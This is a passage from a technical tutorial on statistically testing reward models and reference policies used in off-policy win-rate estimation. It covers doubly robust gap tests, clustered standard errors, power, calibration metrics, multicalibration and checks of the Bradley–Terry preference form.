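and for the policy-side gap it contributes its DR term minus its IS term. The gap is the mean of these numbers. If the records are independent, its squared standard error is their sample variance divided by n. The covariance needs no separate treatment, and the result can't be negative.

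Records often aren't independent, however. A dataset may contain several pairs for each prompt, and if an annotator ranks four responses, the ranking yields six pairs that share responses. The analyst should then add up the deviations within each prompt before squaring them:

SE² = (1/n²) Σ_j ( Σ_{i in prompt j} (d_i − d̄) )².

Suppose each prompt supplies four pairs, and the contributions of any two have a correlation of 0.2. The true variance of the mean is then 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6 times what the formula for independent pairs gives, and a test that ignores this raises false alarms about 12% of the time instead of 5%. If a few annotators labelled most of the data, their habits also make labels correlated across prompts. This affects the reward-side gap but not the policy-side gap, in which the labels cancel.

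The analyst can instead use a bootstrap, which means resampling whole prompts with replacement up to the original number, recomputing both gaps, repeating this at least a thousand times, and using the standard deviation of the results as the standard error. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2007), in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, note that the usual clustered formula relies on having many clusters, and they develop bootstrap methods for when there are few. A set of 2,000 prompts is probably large enough, but eight annotators are too few if the analyst clusters by annotator.

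### The procedure

1. Split the data by prompt. Fit ĝ and π̂_ref on one part and keep the other for the test. Splitting by pair isn't enough, because ĝ could then train on one pair from a prompt and face the test on another.
2. Symmetrise ĝ, or use the longer correction for models that depend on the order of the responses.
3. On the held-out records, compute each record's contribution to both gaps.
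4. Divide each gap by its clustered standard error to get a z-score.
5. Test the two gaps jointly, then separately, with a correction for multiple tests.

A team that downloads a reward model instead of fitting one still has to check the first step, because the model's developers may have trained it on the same public dataset. If data are scarce, the team can avoid wasting any by cross-fitting, which Xu and colleagues mention as an option. The analyst divides the prompts into, say, five groups, fits the models on four, computes the contributions on the fifth, and repeats this until each group has been held out once. The test then covers five slightly different versions of each model, so a rejection concerns the way the team fits its models more than any single checkpoint.

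The joint test combines the two gaps into one statistic using their 2 × 2 covariance matrix, clustered in the same way. If both models are right, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom and exceeds 5.99 only 5% of the time. When ĝ is right, the gaps are uncorrelated, because only the reward-side gap depends on the labels and it averages zero for any given responses. The joint statistic is then close to the sum of the two squared z-scores. For example, if 400 pairs give a reward-side gap of −0.055 with a standard error of 0.010 and a policy-side gap of 0.020 with a standard error of 0.019, the z-scores are −5.5 and 1.05 and the joint statistic is about 31. The joint statistic clearly indicates a fault, and the z-scores point only to the preference model.

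The joint test can also reject when neither gap is significant. Two z-scores of 1.9 give a joint statistic of about 7.2. The analyst then has evidence that something is wrong but not enough to say where.

Adding DM − IS as a third component would make the covariance matrix impossible to invert, because DM − IS equals the policy-side gap minus the reward-side gap and so contains no new information. This is a simple case of a limit that Nawata and McAleer (2013), in *The Maximum Number of Parameters for the Hausman Test*, derive for estimators that solve overlapping sets of equations. A Hausman test can use only as many parameters as there are equations that differ between the two sets.

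The simplest correction for multiple tests is to test each gap at the 2.5% level, which requires a z-score beyond 2.24 instead of 1.96. A less strict option starts with the joint test. If it rejects at the 5% level, the analyst can test each gap at the 5% level, and the chance of wrongly blaming any correct model is still at most 5%. This is because wrongly blaming a model requires a false rejection by the joint test if both models are correct, or by the correct model's own test if only one is.

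Teams that compare many checkpoints need a stronger correction. Ten target policies with two gaps each make 20 tests. If the tests were independent, running each at the 5% level would give a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The tests share data, so the actual figure will differ, but dividing the 5% by 20 keeps that chance at or below 5% however the tests are related.

### A fitted model or a model class

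So far the hypothesis has been that this particular ĝ equals g*. This hypothesis suits a reward model that a team is about to use, since the team will rely on its predictions whatever causes their errors. A researcher may instead want to know whether the model class is correct, for example whether people's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model with certain features. Even if the class is correct, the fitted model is still slightly wrong because its training data were finite, and the standard error has to account for this.

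In the two-response example, the simplest preference model is the share of training pairs in which people preferred A to B. This model class is correctly specified because it can represent any preference between the two. With 200 training pairs, the estimated share has a standard deviation of 0.032 around the true 0.7, which moves the expected reward-side gap up or down by about 0.0097. If the gap is computed on 10,000 held-out records with correct weights, the standard error for a fixed ĝ is only 0.0019, so the test rejects about 70% of the time. These rejections are correct about the fitted ĝ, which is slightly off, but it would be a mistake to conclude from them that the class is misspecified. The right standard error for testing the class is √(0.0097² + 0.0019²), or about 0.0099.

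The bootstrap can include the fitting error if the analyst also resamples the training data and refits the models each time. This is easy for a logistic regression but usually takes too much compute for a reward model built from a language model. Refitting only the final scoring layer takes less compute but leaves out the variation in the rest of the network. π̂_ref also has fitting error if it is a model fine-tuned on the logged responses. If it is instead a checkpoint that the team believes wrote the responses, it has no fitting error, but the team may have identified the wrong checkpoint.

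### Tests that are empty by construction

Some fitting methods make a gap exactly zero on the data used for fitting, whether or not the model is right. Robins and colleagues describe several in missing-data problems. If the analyst fits the outcome regression by weighted least squares, with an intercept and the same inverse-probability weights that DR uses, the weighted errors sum to zero, so the correction disappears and DR equals the regression estimate. Adding the inverse probability to an ordinary regression as an extra variable has the same effect. Both techniques are legitimate ways to build a doubly robust estimate, but the resulting gap can't be used to test the model.

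The second technique carries over directly to preference models. Suppose the score in a Bradley–Terry model includes a term φŵ(y), where φ is a coefficient that training can adjust. At the value of φ that best fits the labels, the derivative of the log-likelihood is zero, which means that

Σ (ŵ1 − ŵ2)(Z − ĝ12) = 0.

The left side is the reward-side gap, up to a constant factor. Weighted regression also has a counterpart, in which the analyst puts the response with the larger weight first in every pair, weights each pair by the difference in weights, and includes an intercept. A large reward model might approximate this without being designed to, if the weights can be reconstructed from features in its final layer.

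The policy-side gap can be uninformative for a similar reason. Robins and colleagues also describe adjusting the weights until the reweighted predictions of the outcome model match their average over the whole sample, which makes DR equal to a weighted estimate. For preference data, this means adjusting ŵ until the reweighted predictions of ĝ match DM. In the two-response example with π̂_ref(A) wrongly set to 0.4, the weights are 2 and 0.333, and the policy-side gap is −0.107. Multiplying both weights by 0.84 closes the gap, but the new weights are 1.68 and 0.28 instead of the correct 1.6 and 0.4. Even the common practice of dividing the weights by their average removes one kind of error that the test could otherwise detect.

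Holding out data only partly solves this, because a model fitted to make the gap zero on the training data will usually keep it small, though not exactly zero, on similar data. That is good for estimating this target policy's win rate, but it makes a small gap weak evidence that the model is right in general. A more informative test uses the weights of a different target policy, which were not used to fit the model.

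### Clipped weights

Analysts often cap large importance weights so that a few records don't dominate the average. Xu and colleagues do this when training a policy. Capping the weights affects the two tests very differently.

The reward-side test remains valid, because a correct preference model gives an average gap of zero whatever the weights are. Kang and Schafer (2007), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, note the same property in missing-data problems. However, the gap no longer measures the full bias of DM. Suppose the preference model in the example overrates A, with ĝ(A, B) = 0.9, and the analyst caps the weights at 1.2, making them 1.2 and 0.4. The gap shrinks from −0.06 to −0.04. In this example, the standard error shrinks by the same factor, so the test's power stays the same. With many possible responses, clipping can make the test more powerful if it shrinks the standard error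 by a larger factor than the gap.

Clipping the weights makes the policy-side test invalid. The test relies on the weights to turn averages over the reference policy's responses into averages over the target policy's, and clipped weights don't do that even when π̂_ref is exactly right. With both models correct and a cap of 1.2, IS falls to 0.44 while DM stays at 0.56. The policy-side gap is then 0.12, so with enough data the test will reject π̂_ref even though it is correct.

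One solution is to use unclipped weights for the policy-side test and accept the extra noise. Another is to keep the clipping and multiply the prediction for each new response y by the smaller of 1 and c/ŵ(y), where c is the cap. If π̂_ref is correct, the two sides then have the same mean again. In the example, predictions for A are multiplied by 0.75 and predictions for B are unchanged, so the adjusted DM is also 0.44 and the gap closes. This version doesn't require coverage, since a new response that the reference policy would never write gets a factor of zero. However, it puts less weight on the responses for which the two policies differ most.

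### How many pairs a test needs

For a gap of true size δ whose contributions have a variance of V per pair, a two-sided test at the 5% level has 80% power when the number of independent pairs is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² V / δ² ≈ 7.85 V / δ².

The first number in the brackets is the z-score needed to reject, and the second is the extra margin needed to reject 80% of the time.

In the two-response example with ĝ(A, B) = 0.9 and correct weights, half the pairs contain two identical responses and contribute nothing to the reward-side gap. In 35% of all pairs, people choose A over B, to which the model assigns probability 0.9, and the contribution is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. In the remaining 15%, they choose B over A, to which the model assigns probability 0.1, and the contribution is 0.6 × (−0.9) = −0.54. The mean contribution is −0.06 and the variance is 0.0414, so the test needs 7.85 × 0.0414 /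 0.0036, or about 90 pairs. At the 2.5% level it needs about 109.

The policy-side test is similar. When only π̂_ref is wrong, with π̂_ref(A) = 0.4, the gap is −0.107 and the variance is 0.140, so the test requires about 97 pairs, which don't need labels.

Real pipelines will usually need many more, mainly because their weights vary more. If ĝ is nearly right, the variance of the reward-side contributions is approximately

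V ≈ ¼ E[ (ŵ1 − ŵ2)² g*12 (1 − g*12) ].

The two responses are independent draws, so with correct weights the average of (ŵ1 − ŵ2)² is twice the variance of the weights. The factor g*12(1 − g*12) is at most ¼, which it reaches when people are evenly split. V is therefore at most about one eighth of the variance of the weights, and for a gap of a given size, the required number of pairs grows in proportion to that variance. For evenly split preferences the formula gives:

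| Variance of the weights | Pairs to detect a gap of 0.06 | Pairs to detect a gap of 0.02 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.36 (as in the example) | 98 | 880 |
| 1 | 270 | 2,500 |
| 10 | 2,700 | 25,000 |
| 100 | 27,000 | 250,000 |

A response's weight is the product of one ratio per token, so the weights of long responses can easily have very high variance. The normal approximation behind the formula also gets worse when a few records have very large weights.

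Low power is common even in simpler problems. In one of Woutersen and Hausman's simulations, the standard Hausman test detected a real violation in 8% of samples with 200 observations and 17% of samples with 800. *Cross-Fitted Doubly Robust Estimation with Student-t Outcome Engines* (2026) left nonlinear terms out of its working models in simulated datasets of 650 observations. Even averaging over 500 such datasets didn't distinguish the regression, weighted and doubly robust estimates by their bias. The largest bias was 0.018, while the typical error in a single dataset was around 0.2, so a test on any one dataset would have had almost no chance of detecting the omission.

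The standard error shows how to interpret an insignificant gap. According to Hausman, a small difference with a small standard error is little evidence of misspecification, while a large standard error only shows that the test lacks power. For example, a policy-side gap of 0.01 is reassuring if its standard error is 0.008, but uninformative if its standard error is 0.08.

### Very large samples and tolerances

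With enough data, the test has the opposite problem and rejects almost every reward model, even when the error is too small to matter. No neural network trained on finite data will match human preferences exactly, so almost every reward model has a nonzero gap. The standard error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and the gap does not, so the test will eventually detect it. With the variance from the example, about 81,000 pairs are enough to detect a gap of 0.002 with 80% power, but few decisions would depend on an error of 0.2 percentage points in a win rate. A π̂_ref fitted to logged text has the same problem.

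In an example from Stata's manual, the test rejects decisively although the estimates differ only modestly. The example compares two models of women's wages using 28,494 observations on 4,710 women and gets a statistic of 260, where 7.81 would have been enough to reject at the 5% level. Yet the models estimate that an extra year of work experience raises wages by about 3.8% and 4.3%. Whether half a percentage point matters depends on what the estimate is for. Woutersen and Hausman think tests based on differences have an advantage because they show the researcher how far apart the estimates are as well as whether the difference is statistically significant. Some other specification tests show only statistical significance.

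Teams should therefore choose a tolerance before looking at the results and report it with the gap and its confidence interval. The tolerance should depend on the decision. Suppose a new model needs a win rate of 0.55 to replace the old one. If DM gives 0.62, an error of 0.02 is harmless, but if DM gives 0.56, the same error could reverse the decision. Kang and Schafer offer a rule of thumb for a different purpose, which is to keep confidence intervals and tests reliable. These start to deteriorate when an estimate's bias exceeds about 40% of its standard deviation, or 0.008 if DM has a standard error of 0.02.

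To show that a gap is within the tolerance, the analyst can reverse the usual test and check whether the gap's whole 90% confidence interval lies within the tolerance. This test wrongly passes a gap outside the tolerance at most 5% of the time. For example, a gap of −0.004 with a standard error of 0.005 has an interval from about −0.012 to 0.004, well inside a tolerance of 0.02. Noise from a small sample widens the interval, which makes the test harder to pass. In the two-response example with a correct preference model, the analyst needs about 810 pairs for an 80% chance of showing that the reward-side gap is within 0.02, nine times as many as are needed to detect a gap of 0.06.

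## The case for checking the reward model directly through calibration

The reward-side gap tests the preference model through importance weights, which can make the test very noisy. It is simpler to leave the weights out. A preference model gives a probability for every logged pair, and people have already chosen between the two responses, so an analyst can compare the probabilities with the choices. If the model predicts 70% for some group of pairs, people should pick the first response in about 70% of them. A model for which this holds at every level of prediction is calibrated:

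P(Z = 1 | ĝ12 = p) = p for every p.

Checking the reward model's calibration directly doesn't require π̂_ref, so it works even when nobody can identify the dataset's author. A failure can come from the preference model or the labels, but never from the reference policy. The check also needs no responses from the target policy, so a team could check its reward model once and then use it to evaluate any number of policies, provided that calibration on the logged pairs carries over to other pairs.

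As with the gaps, the labels must come from prompts that the developers did not use to fit ĝ.

### The reliability curve

To draw a reliability curve, the analyst computes ĝ12 for every held-out pair and groups pairs with similar predictions. For each group, the analyst then plots the share of pairs in which people chose the first response against the average prediction. If the model is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation. In a group of 200 pairs with a true rate of 0.7, the observed share has a standard error of about 0.03, so a point 0.02 off the line could easily be due to chance.

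Preference datasets often store the chosen response in a fixed position, which distorts reliability diagrams. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) always put the preferred item second, so every label was the same and the diagrams covered only half the range of probabilities. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, avoids this by entering each pair twice, once in each order, with the label reversed to match. This makes the curve symmetric around the point (0.5, 0.5). An overconfident model gives a curve flatter than the diagonal, because people's choices are closer to even than it predicts, and an underconfident model gives an S-shape. The extra copies add no new information, so standard errors should still use the original number of pairs.

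### Expected calibration error

The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the curve to one number. With n pairs in total and n_m pairs in bin m,

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) · | observed share in bin m − average prediction in bin m |.

Suppose 600 pairs have an average prediction of 0.60 and an observed share of 0.58, while another 400 have an average prediction of 0.90 and an observed share of 0.80. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.052.

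Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on the width of the bins. Wide bins can hide errors, because an overestimate at 0.62 and an underestimate at 0.68 can cancel in a bin that runs from 0.6 to 0.7. Narrow bins contain few pairs, so the observed shares differ from the predictions by chance, and because ECE uses absolute values, these differences add up instead of canceling. If 1,000 pairs are spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model has an expected ECE of about 0.03. To find the baseline for a calibrated model, an analyst can repeatedly simulate labels from the model's predictions and compute the ECE each time.

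A useless model can also have a very low ECE. As *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) points out, a model that always predicts the dataset's average gets an ECE of zero. When each pair appears in both orders, that average is 0.5, so a preference model that outputs 0.5 for every pair is perfectly calibrated. DM then gives every policy a win rate of 0.5.

The Brier score, the average of (Z − ĝ12)², does penalise such a model. But it doesn't fall to zero for a perfect model either, because people's choices vary. On pairs where people split 70–30, the best achievable score is 0.21. The Brier score is therefore more useful for comparing two preference models on the same pairs than for deciding whether one of them is right.

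ECE also discards the sign of each error. *SWE-RM* (2025), a paper on a reward model for coding agents, defines the bias at score α as the observed success rate minus α, and ECE approximates the average size of this bias. DM averages the model's predictions over the target policy's comparisons, so overestimates and underestimates can cancel. Two models with the same ECE can therefore give win rates that are wrong by very different amounts.

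### The slope and the intercept

For a reward model, there is a more sensitive check than the binned curve. Let Δ = r(X, Y1) − r(X, Y2) be the difference in scores. The analyst fits a logistic regression of the labels on Δ:

P(Z = 1) = σ(a + bΔ).

Setting a = 0 and b = 1 reproduces the reward model's own predictions, so the check tests whether the fitted values differ from these by more than chance would explain.

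A slope other than 1 means the scores are on the wrong scale. If the slope b is 0.5, a two-point lead wins only σ(1) = 73% of the time, not the 88% the model predicts, so the model is overconfident. A slope above 1 means it is underconfident. With 2,000 independent pairs and score differences with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the slope is about 0.06, so a slope of 0.85 would be clear evidence of overconfidence. This precision doesn't depend on how far the target policy is from the reference policy.

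A nonzero intercept means that presentation order affects which response people choose. With a = 0.2, people choose the first of two equally scored responses 55% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce this, because a Bradley–Terry model always gives equally scored responses 50% each. The cause is usually the annotators' habits or the interface, and retraining the reward model won't remove the effect. The test requires Y1 to be the response that people saw first. If the dataset always lists the chosen response first, every label is 1 and the regression has no finite solution. Shuffling the order makes it possible to estimate the slope, but removes the information about which response people saw first.

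The regression summarises calibration with two numbers, so it can miss a bend in the calibration curve. For example, a model that is overconfident about small leads and underconfident about large ones can still have a slope of 1. A slope of 1 also does not show that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry form, which must be tested separately.

### Why the scale matters for the win rate

Doubling every score from a reward model doesn't change which response wins each pair, so the model's accuracy on a benchmark stays the same. But it does change the probabilities that DM averages.

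In the earlier example with responses A and B, the true win rate is 0.56 and the correct score difference is log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. If the reward model doubles this difference, ĝ(A, B) rises to 0.84 and DM rises to 0.60. If the reward model halves it, ĝ(A, B) falls to 0.60 and DM falls to 0.53.

A wrong scale can even make the worse policy look better. Suppose the target policy's response leads the reference response by 0.5 points on 70% of prompts and trails it by 2 points on the other 30%. The true win rate is 0.7 × 0.622 + 0.3 × 0.119 = 0.47, so people prefer the reference policy overall. With doubled scores, the leads become 1 and −4, and DM gives 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.018 = 0.52. The large deficits were already close to certain losses, so doubling them lowers the win rate less than doubling the small leads raises it.

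The repair is easy, since the team only has to multiply every score by the fitted slope. This is a form of Platt scaling, a standard method that maps raw scores to probabilities with a fitted slope and intercept. The team then needs to test the result on other held-out data, because refitting the slope on the same data would give exactly 1.

### What published checks have found

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reported the best-known early check, on Anthropic's preference models. They held out 35% of their comparisons and plotted how often a model agreed with the human choice against Δ, the difference between the two scores. A calibrated model should follow the curve 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)). Models trained and tested only on helpfulness comparisons were "very well calibrated". Models trained on a mixture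 of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly underconfident, meaning people agreed with them more often than the scores implied.

Bai and colleagues concluded that if the scores are calibrated, the reward a policy reaches in training predicts how often people will prefer it, which makes this approach appealing. They said this holds only when the policy's responses resemble the reward model's training data and their scores lie within the range the calibration plot covered. They also reported significant failures when reinforcement learning pushed scores much higher, and they recommended collecting new comparisons as the policy improves. One of their test cases shows how a calibrated model can fail on unfamiliar text. Researchers wrote a fluent but subtly wrong explanation of US presidential elections, and the preference models scored it much higher than an honest admission of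 ignorance. Bai and colleagues suggest that this happened because the models had trained only on responses written by language models.

The plot also combines both orders of presentation, so it can't show a position effect. The dataset leaves out comparisons in which the annotator expressed only the weakest available preference, but DM has to predict the outcome of close comparisons too. A model calibrated on clear preferences will probably be overconfident about close ones.

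The most systematic recent study covers a public benchmark. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, evaluated the Bradley–Terry reward models on the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, where each prompt comes with four responses and one of them is correct. They converted the four scores into each response's probability of being the best, pooled these probabilities over all prompts and positions, and computed the ECE with ten bins of equal width. They excluded the benchmark's "Ties" category, which can have several correct answers, and two models whose scores don't have a Bradley–Terry interpretation. (Their formula divides each response's utility by the sum of all four. For a Bradley–Terry model, the utility has to be the exponential of the score, because dividing the raw scores would give probabilities that change when a constant is added to every score.)

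Well-calibrated models also tended to be accurate. Their ranking by ECE correlated strongly, but not perfectly, with their ranking on the leaderboard. The correlation was strongest for safety and for detecting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that a small mistake in mathematics can ruin an answer, which makes a model's confidence a poorer guide to its accuracy.

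This is evidence that calibration measures something accuracy leaves out, but it isn't quite the evidence DM needs. The benchmark has one correct answer per prompt, so a model is calibrated on it when its confidence matches its chance of finding that answer. DM needs the share of people who prefer one response to another, which may be 60% even when a benchmark lists a single winner. Picking the best of four responses is also a different task from comparing two, and Thies and colleagues prove that calibration for top positions doesn't imply calibration for smaller comparisons, or vice versa.

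Other recent figures are hard to compare because each uses its own definition:

- *RewardUQ* trained models on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 62,000 comparisons, and tested them on the original RewardBench. The models had ECEs below 0.1 there. The selection procedure had only accepted settings with an ECE of at most 0.05 on held-out UltraFeedback data. Smaller models mostly predicted probabilities near 0.5 and were slightly overconfident when they did commit.
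- *WildReward* (2026), which learns from conversations with real users, reports an average discrepancy of less than 3%. It first fitted a slope and an intercept to half of the test data, so the figure describes the rescaled scores and doesn't show whether the original scale was right.
- *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reduced the ECE on RewardBench from 26.7% for a baseline model to 5.2% for its best model, while accuracy rose from 70% to 91%. This ECE concerns whether the model places a response in the right quality tier (bad, normal or good), not which of two responses people prefer.

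*InfAlign* (2024) uses "calibration" in a different sense, to mean that a response's score matches its rank among the reference policy's responses to the same prompt. Its finding that reward models are "typically miscalibrated" is therefore not direct evidence about predicted preferences.

### Whether calibration carries over to the target policy

Each of these checks multiplies the residual, Z − ĝ12, by some function of the prompt and the two responses, and tests whether the product averages to zero.

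| Check | Function that multiplies the residual |
| --- | --- |
| One point on the reliability curve | 1 if ĝ12 is in the bin, otherwise 0 |
| ECE | The same functions, one for each bin, with the absolute averages added up |
| Intercept | 1 |
| Slope | Δ, the difference in scores |
| Reward-side gap | ½ (ŵ1 − ŵ2) |

The entries for the intercept and slope follow from the logistic regression. At a = 0 and b = 1, the derivatives of its log-likelihood with respect to a and b are Σ(Z − ĝ12) and ΣΔ(Z − ĝ12), so a = 0 and b = 1 fit best exactly when both sums are zero.

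A correct preference model passes every check, for the same reason that its reward-side gap averages zero. But a wrong model also passes any check whose function is unrelated to its errors. The reward-side gap can reveal errors that calibration misses because its function depends on the target policy's responses, while the functions in the calibration checks depend only on the model's own scores.

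Suppose a preference model predicts 0.70 for a large group of logged pairs. In half of them, the favoured response is better because it is more accurate, and people choose it 80% of the time. In the other half, it is merely longer, and people choose it 60% of the time. The average is 0.70, so the group's point lies on the diagonal of the calibration plot, and more data won't move it. Now suppose the new policy has learned to write long answers, and 90% of its comparisons in this group resemble the second half. People prefer its responses in 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 62% of these comparisons, while DM still uses 0.70.

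The error shows up when the residuals are weighted by how often the new policy's comparisons include each kind of pair, relative to the log. The weight is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for the first half's kind of pair and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for the second half's. The average residual is +0.1 in the first half and −0.1 in the second, so the weighted average is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 − 0.5 × 1.8 × 0.1 = −0.08, which equals 0.62 − 0.70.

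Calibration would be enough if the weights depended only on the model's predictions. The policy that maximises reward with a KL penalty, from which DPO is derived, comes close to this. Its weights are exp(r/β) divided by a constant for each prompt, so they depend on the level of the scores as well as the difference between them. An ordinary reliability curve puts a pair with scores of 1 and 0 in the same bin as a pair with scores of 9 and 8, although the optimised policy is far more likely to produce responses like those in the second pair. A team that plans to optimise against its reward model should therefore draw separate curves for low-scoring and high-scoring pairs. Comparing accuracy alone would be misleading, because a calibrated model should be less accurate on pairs with similar scores. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy falls when both responses score highly, but they note that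 such responses also tend to have similar scores.

Experiments suggest that calibration sometimes carries over to new models' answers and sometimes doesn't. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) calibrated two versions of a language model judge on answers from four models, froze them, and used each to train a fifth model, Qwen3-1.7B. Over 25,600 of the new policy's answers, one version had an ECE of 0.074 and the other 0.141, even though both were calibrated on the same data. The better-calibrated version's average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, so the policy did not learn to exploit it. This is encouraging, but the judge was predicting correctness, which can be checked against an answer key, and human preferences may be harder to predict on new kinds of text. *Know What You Don't Know* found that process reward models, which score partial solutions, overestimated the chance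 of success when weaker models wrote the solutions.

### Multicalibration

In the example with the 0.70 predictions, drawing a separate curve for each half would have revealed the errors immediately. Multicalibration generalises this idea to a whole collection of functions. Kim, Kern and colleagues, in *Universal adaptability*, a paper from 2022, call a predictor p̃ multicalibrated over a collection C if

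| E[ c(X) · (Y − p̃(X)) ] | ≤ α for every function c in C,

where X is the input, Y is the outcome and α is a small tolerance. The concept comes from research on algorithmic fairness, where the functions pick out groups of people and the aim is to avoid predictions that are systematically wrong for any group. Kim and colleagues' definition is the weaker of two in use, and many researchers call it multiaccuracy. For a preference model, the input is the prompt with both responses, the outcome is Z and the predictor is ĝ.

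Kim and colleagues show when such a predictor stays accurate on a different population. The argument takes only a few lines. Let ω be the true ratio between how common a pair is among the target policy's comparisons and how common it is in the log. For a comparison with the target policy's response in first place, ω is the weight w1. The true win rate minus the expected value of DM is then E[ω(Z − ĝ12)]. Take any function c from the collection and split ω into c and a remainder:

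E[ω(Z − ĝ12)] = E[c(Z − ĝ12)] + E[(ω − c)(Z − ĝ12)].

Multicalibration keeps the first term within α. The residual is at most 1 in absolute value, so the second term is at most E|ω − c|. The error in DM is therefore at most α plus the distance from the true weights to the nearest function in the collection. Nobody has to compute the weights or know which function is nearest. Kim and colleagues call this property universal adaptability, because a single predictor fitted only to the original data can perform comparably to weighting designed for each new population. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) extends the theory to other measures of prediction error and gives conditions under which the predictor also remains multicalibrated in the new population.

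Kim and colleagues build such a predictor with an algorithm that repeatedly regresses the residuals on the functions in C, finds one that predicts them, and adjusts the predictions to remove the pattern. They tested it by using a US health survey of 20,050 adults to estimate 15-year mortality in the population of a second survey. Mortality was 27.7% in the first survey and 17.6% in the second. Weighting the first survey to resemble the second gave an estimate that was off by 2.4 percentage points. An ordinary random forest was off by 1.1 points, and a multicalibrated one by 0.5. The correction reduced the error for people aged 18 to 24 from 6.0 points to 1.8, but increased it for people aged 75 and over from 0.5 to 2.2.

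The choice of functions matters. In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues estimated voter turnout from online interviews while exaggerating the difference between the two populations. A predictor corrected with decision trees did well when a decision tree had generated the difference, but made considerable errors when a logistic model had generated it.

The theorem's bound is pessimistic for reward models. No simple function will closely approximate the weights of long responses, but only the part of the weights related to the preference model's errors matters. If those errors depend only on the difference in length, then E[ω(Z − ĝ12)] depends only on the average weight at each difference in length. In that case, a collection of functions of length is enough, however complicated the individual weights are.

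To audit the reward model, the analyst lists the ways in which the target policy is likely to differ from the log, such as longer answers, more bullet points, fewer refusals or more flattery, and regresses the residuals on the differences between the two responses in these features. Prompt topic needs a different test, because when each pair appears in both orders, the two copies have opposite residuals. Multiplying the residuals by an indicator for, say, coding questions therefore always gives an average of zero, however badly the model judges code. The analyst should first multiply the indicator by something that changes sign when the responses swap places, such as the score difference, which tests whether the scale is right for coding questions.

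A team can add the importance weights, clipped or not, to the list of functions, so it doesn't have to choose between calibration checks and the reward-side gap. No function can test the preference model on responses that the reference policy never writes. A reward model can therefore be calibrated on every logged pair and still be badly wrong about the new policy's responses. The remedy is to have people judge some of those responses and average the residuals directly.

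## Testing whether the Bradley–Terry form fits the preferences

A reward-side gap or a poor calibration curve is evidence that ĝ is wrong, but developers can't tell the cause from either one. They may have fitted the scores badly, in which case more labels or a larger network should help. Or people's choices may not follow any set of scores. In that case, more data only brings ĝ closer to the best Bradley–Terry approximation, and developers need a general preference model, which doesn't score each response separately.

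Labels on a single pair can't separate these faults, because some difference in scores reproduces any probability between 0 and 1. The minimum is three responses to the same prompt. They have three pairwise probabilities but only two free score differences, so the Bradley–Terry form imposes one constraint:

P(A beats B) · P(B beats C) · P(C beats A) = P(B beats A) · P(C beats B) · P(A beats C).

The Bradley–Terry form places (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 independent constraints on the preferences among n responses to a prompt, so four responses give three constraints and two give none. A dataset with one pair per prompt can therefore test the form only together with assumptions about how scores depend on features that prompts share, such as length.

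### How pooled annotators break the form

Pooled preferences can violate the Bradley–Terry form even if every annotator follows it. Suppose half the annotators value detail and score responses A, B and C at 6, 3 and 0, while the other half are indifferent. In the pooled labels, A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 73% of the time, and A beats C 75% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model that matches the first two rates predicts 88% for the third. It can't represent a population in which half the people are indifferent however much the responses differ.

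Three groups of equal size can even produce a cycle. For example, one group could score A, B and C at 4, 2 and 0, another could give those scores to B, C and A, and the third could give them to C, A and B. The pooled groups would then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 59% of the time. If each pair is compared equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

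Human data provide some evidence of such mixtures. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry models to answers from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a runaway car should hit. The effective number of components, which is 1 if a single set of scores has all the weight, was 2.57 for the human answers (95% interval 2.48 to 2.67). Moral dilemmas probably divide people more than most chatbot answers do, so the figure may not apply to ordinary preference data.

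Detecting a misfit is easier than identifying the annotator groups that cause it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise preferences alone can't identify hidden annotator types, and that identifying them requires rankings of at least three responses. But a general preference model can learn the win rate without group labels, because the target g* is the population's average preference.

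### Testing the comparisons directly

A cycle in the raw labels is weak evidence against the Bradley–Terry form. If people are evenly split on all three pairs among three responses, one label per pair produces a cycle 25% of the time. A test has to show that violations are larger or more frequent than chance would produce.

Chawla and colleagues tested a weaker condition than Bradley–Terry, called strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Any model that gives each response one score and adds independent noise from a common distribution satisfies this condition. They asked seven open-weight language models to compare 50 items on each of four tasks, such as choosing the funnier of two jokes, and repeated every pair in four wordings and both orders. Even within a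 fixed wording and order, the violations were too large for a single noisy ordering to explain, with p < 0.01 for every combination of model and task. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

These were the models' own choices, so the result applies most directly to datasets labeled by a language model and less directly to those labeled by people. The condition is also easy to meet. The 73%, 73% and 75% in the detail example satisfy it, although they clearly violate the Bradley–Terry constraint.

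Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, test the full form. Their null hypothesis is that some set of positive strengths generated all the comparisons. The test starts with a random walk over the items. From item i, the walk picks another item j and moves there with a probability proportional to p_ij, the chance that j beats i. Let π_i here be the share of time the walk spends at item i in the long run. If the Bradley–Terry form holds, these shares are proportional to the strengths, and for every pair

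(π_i + π_j) · p_ij − π_j = 0.

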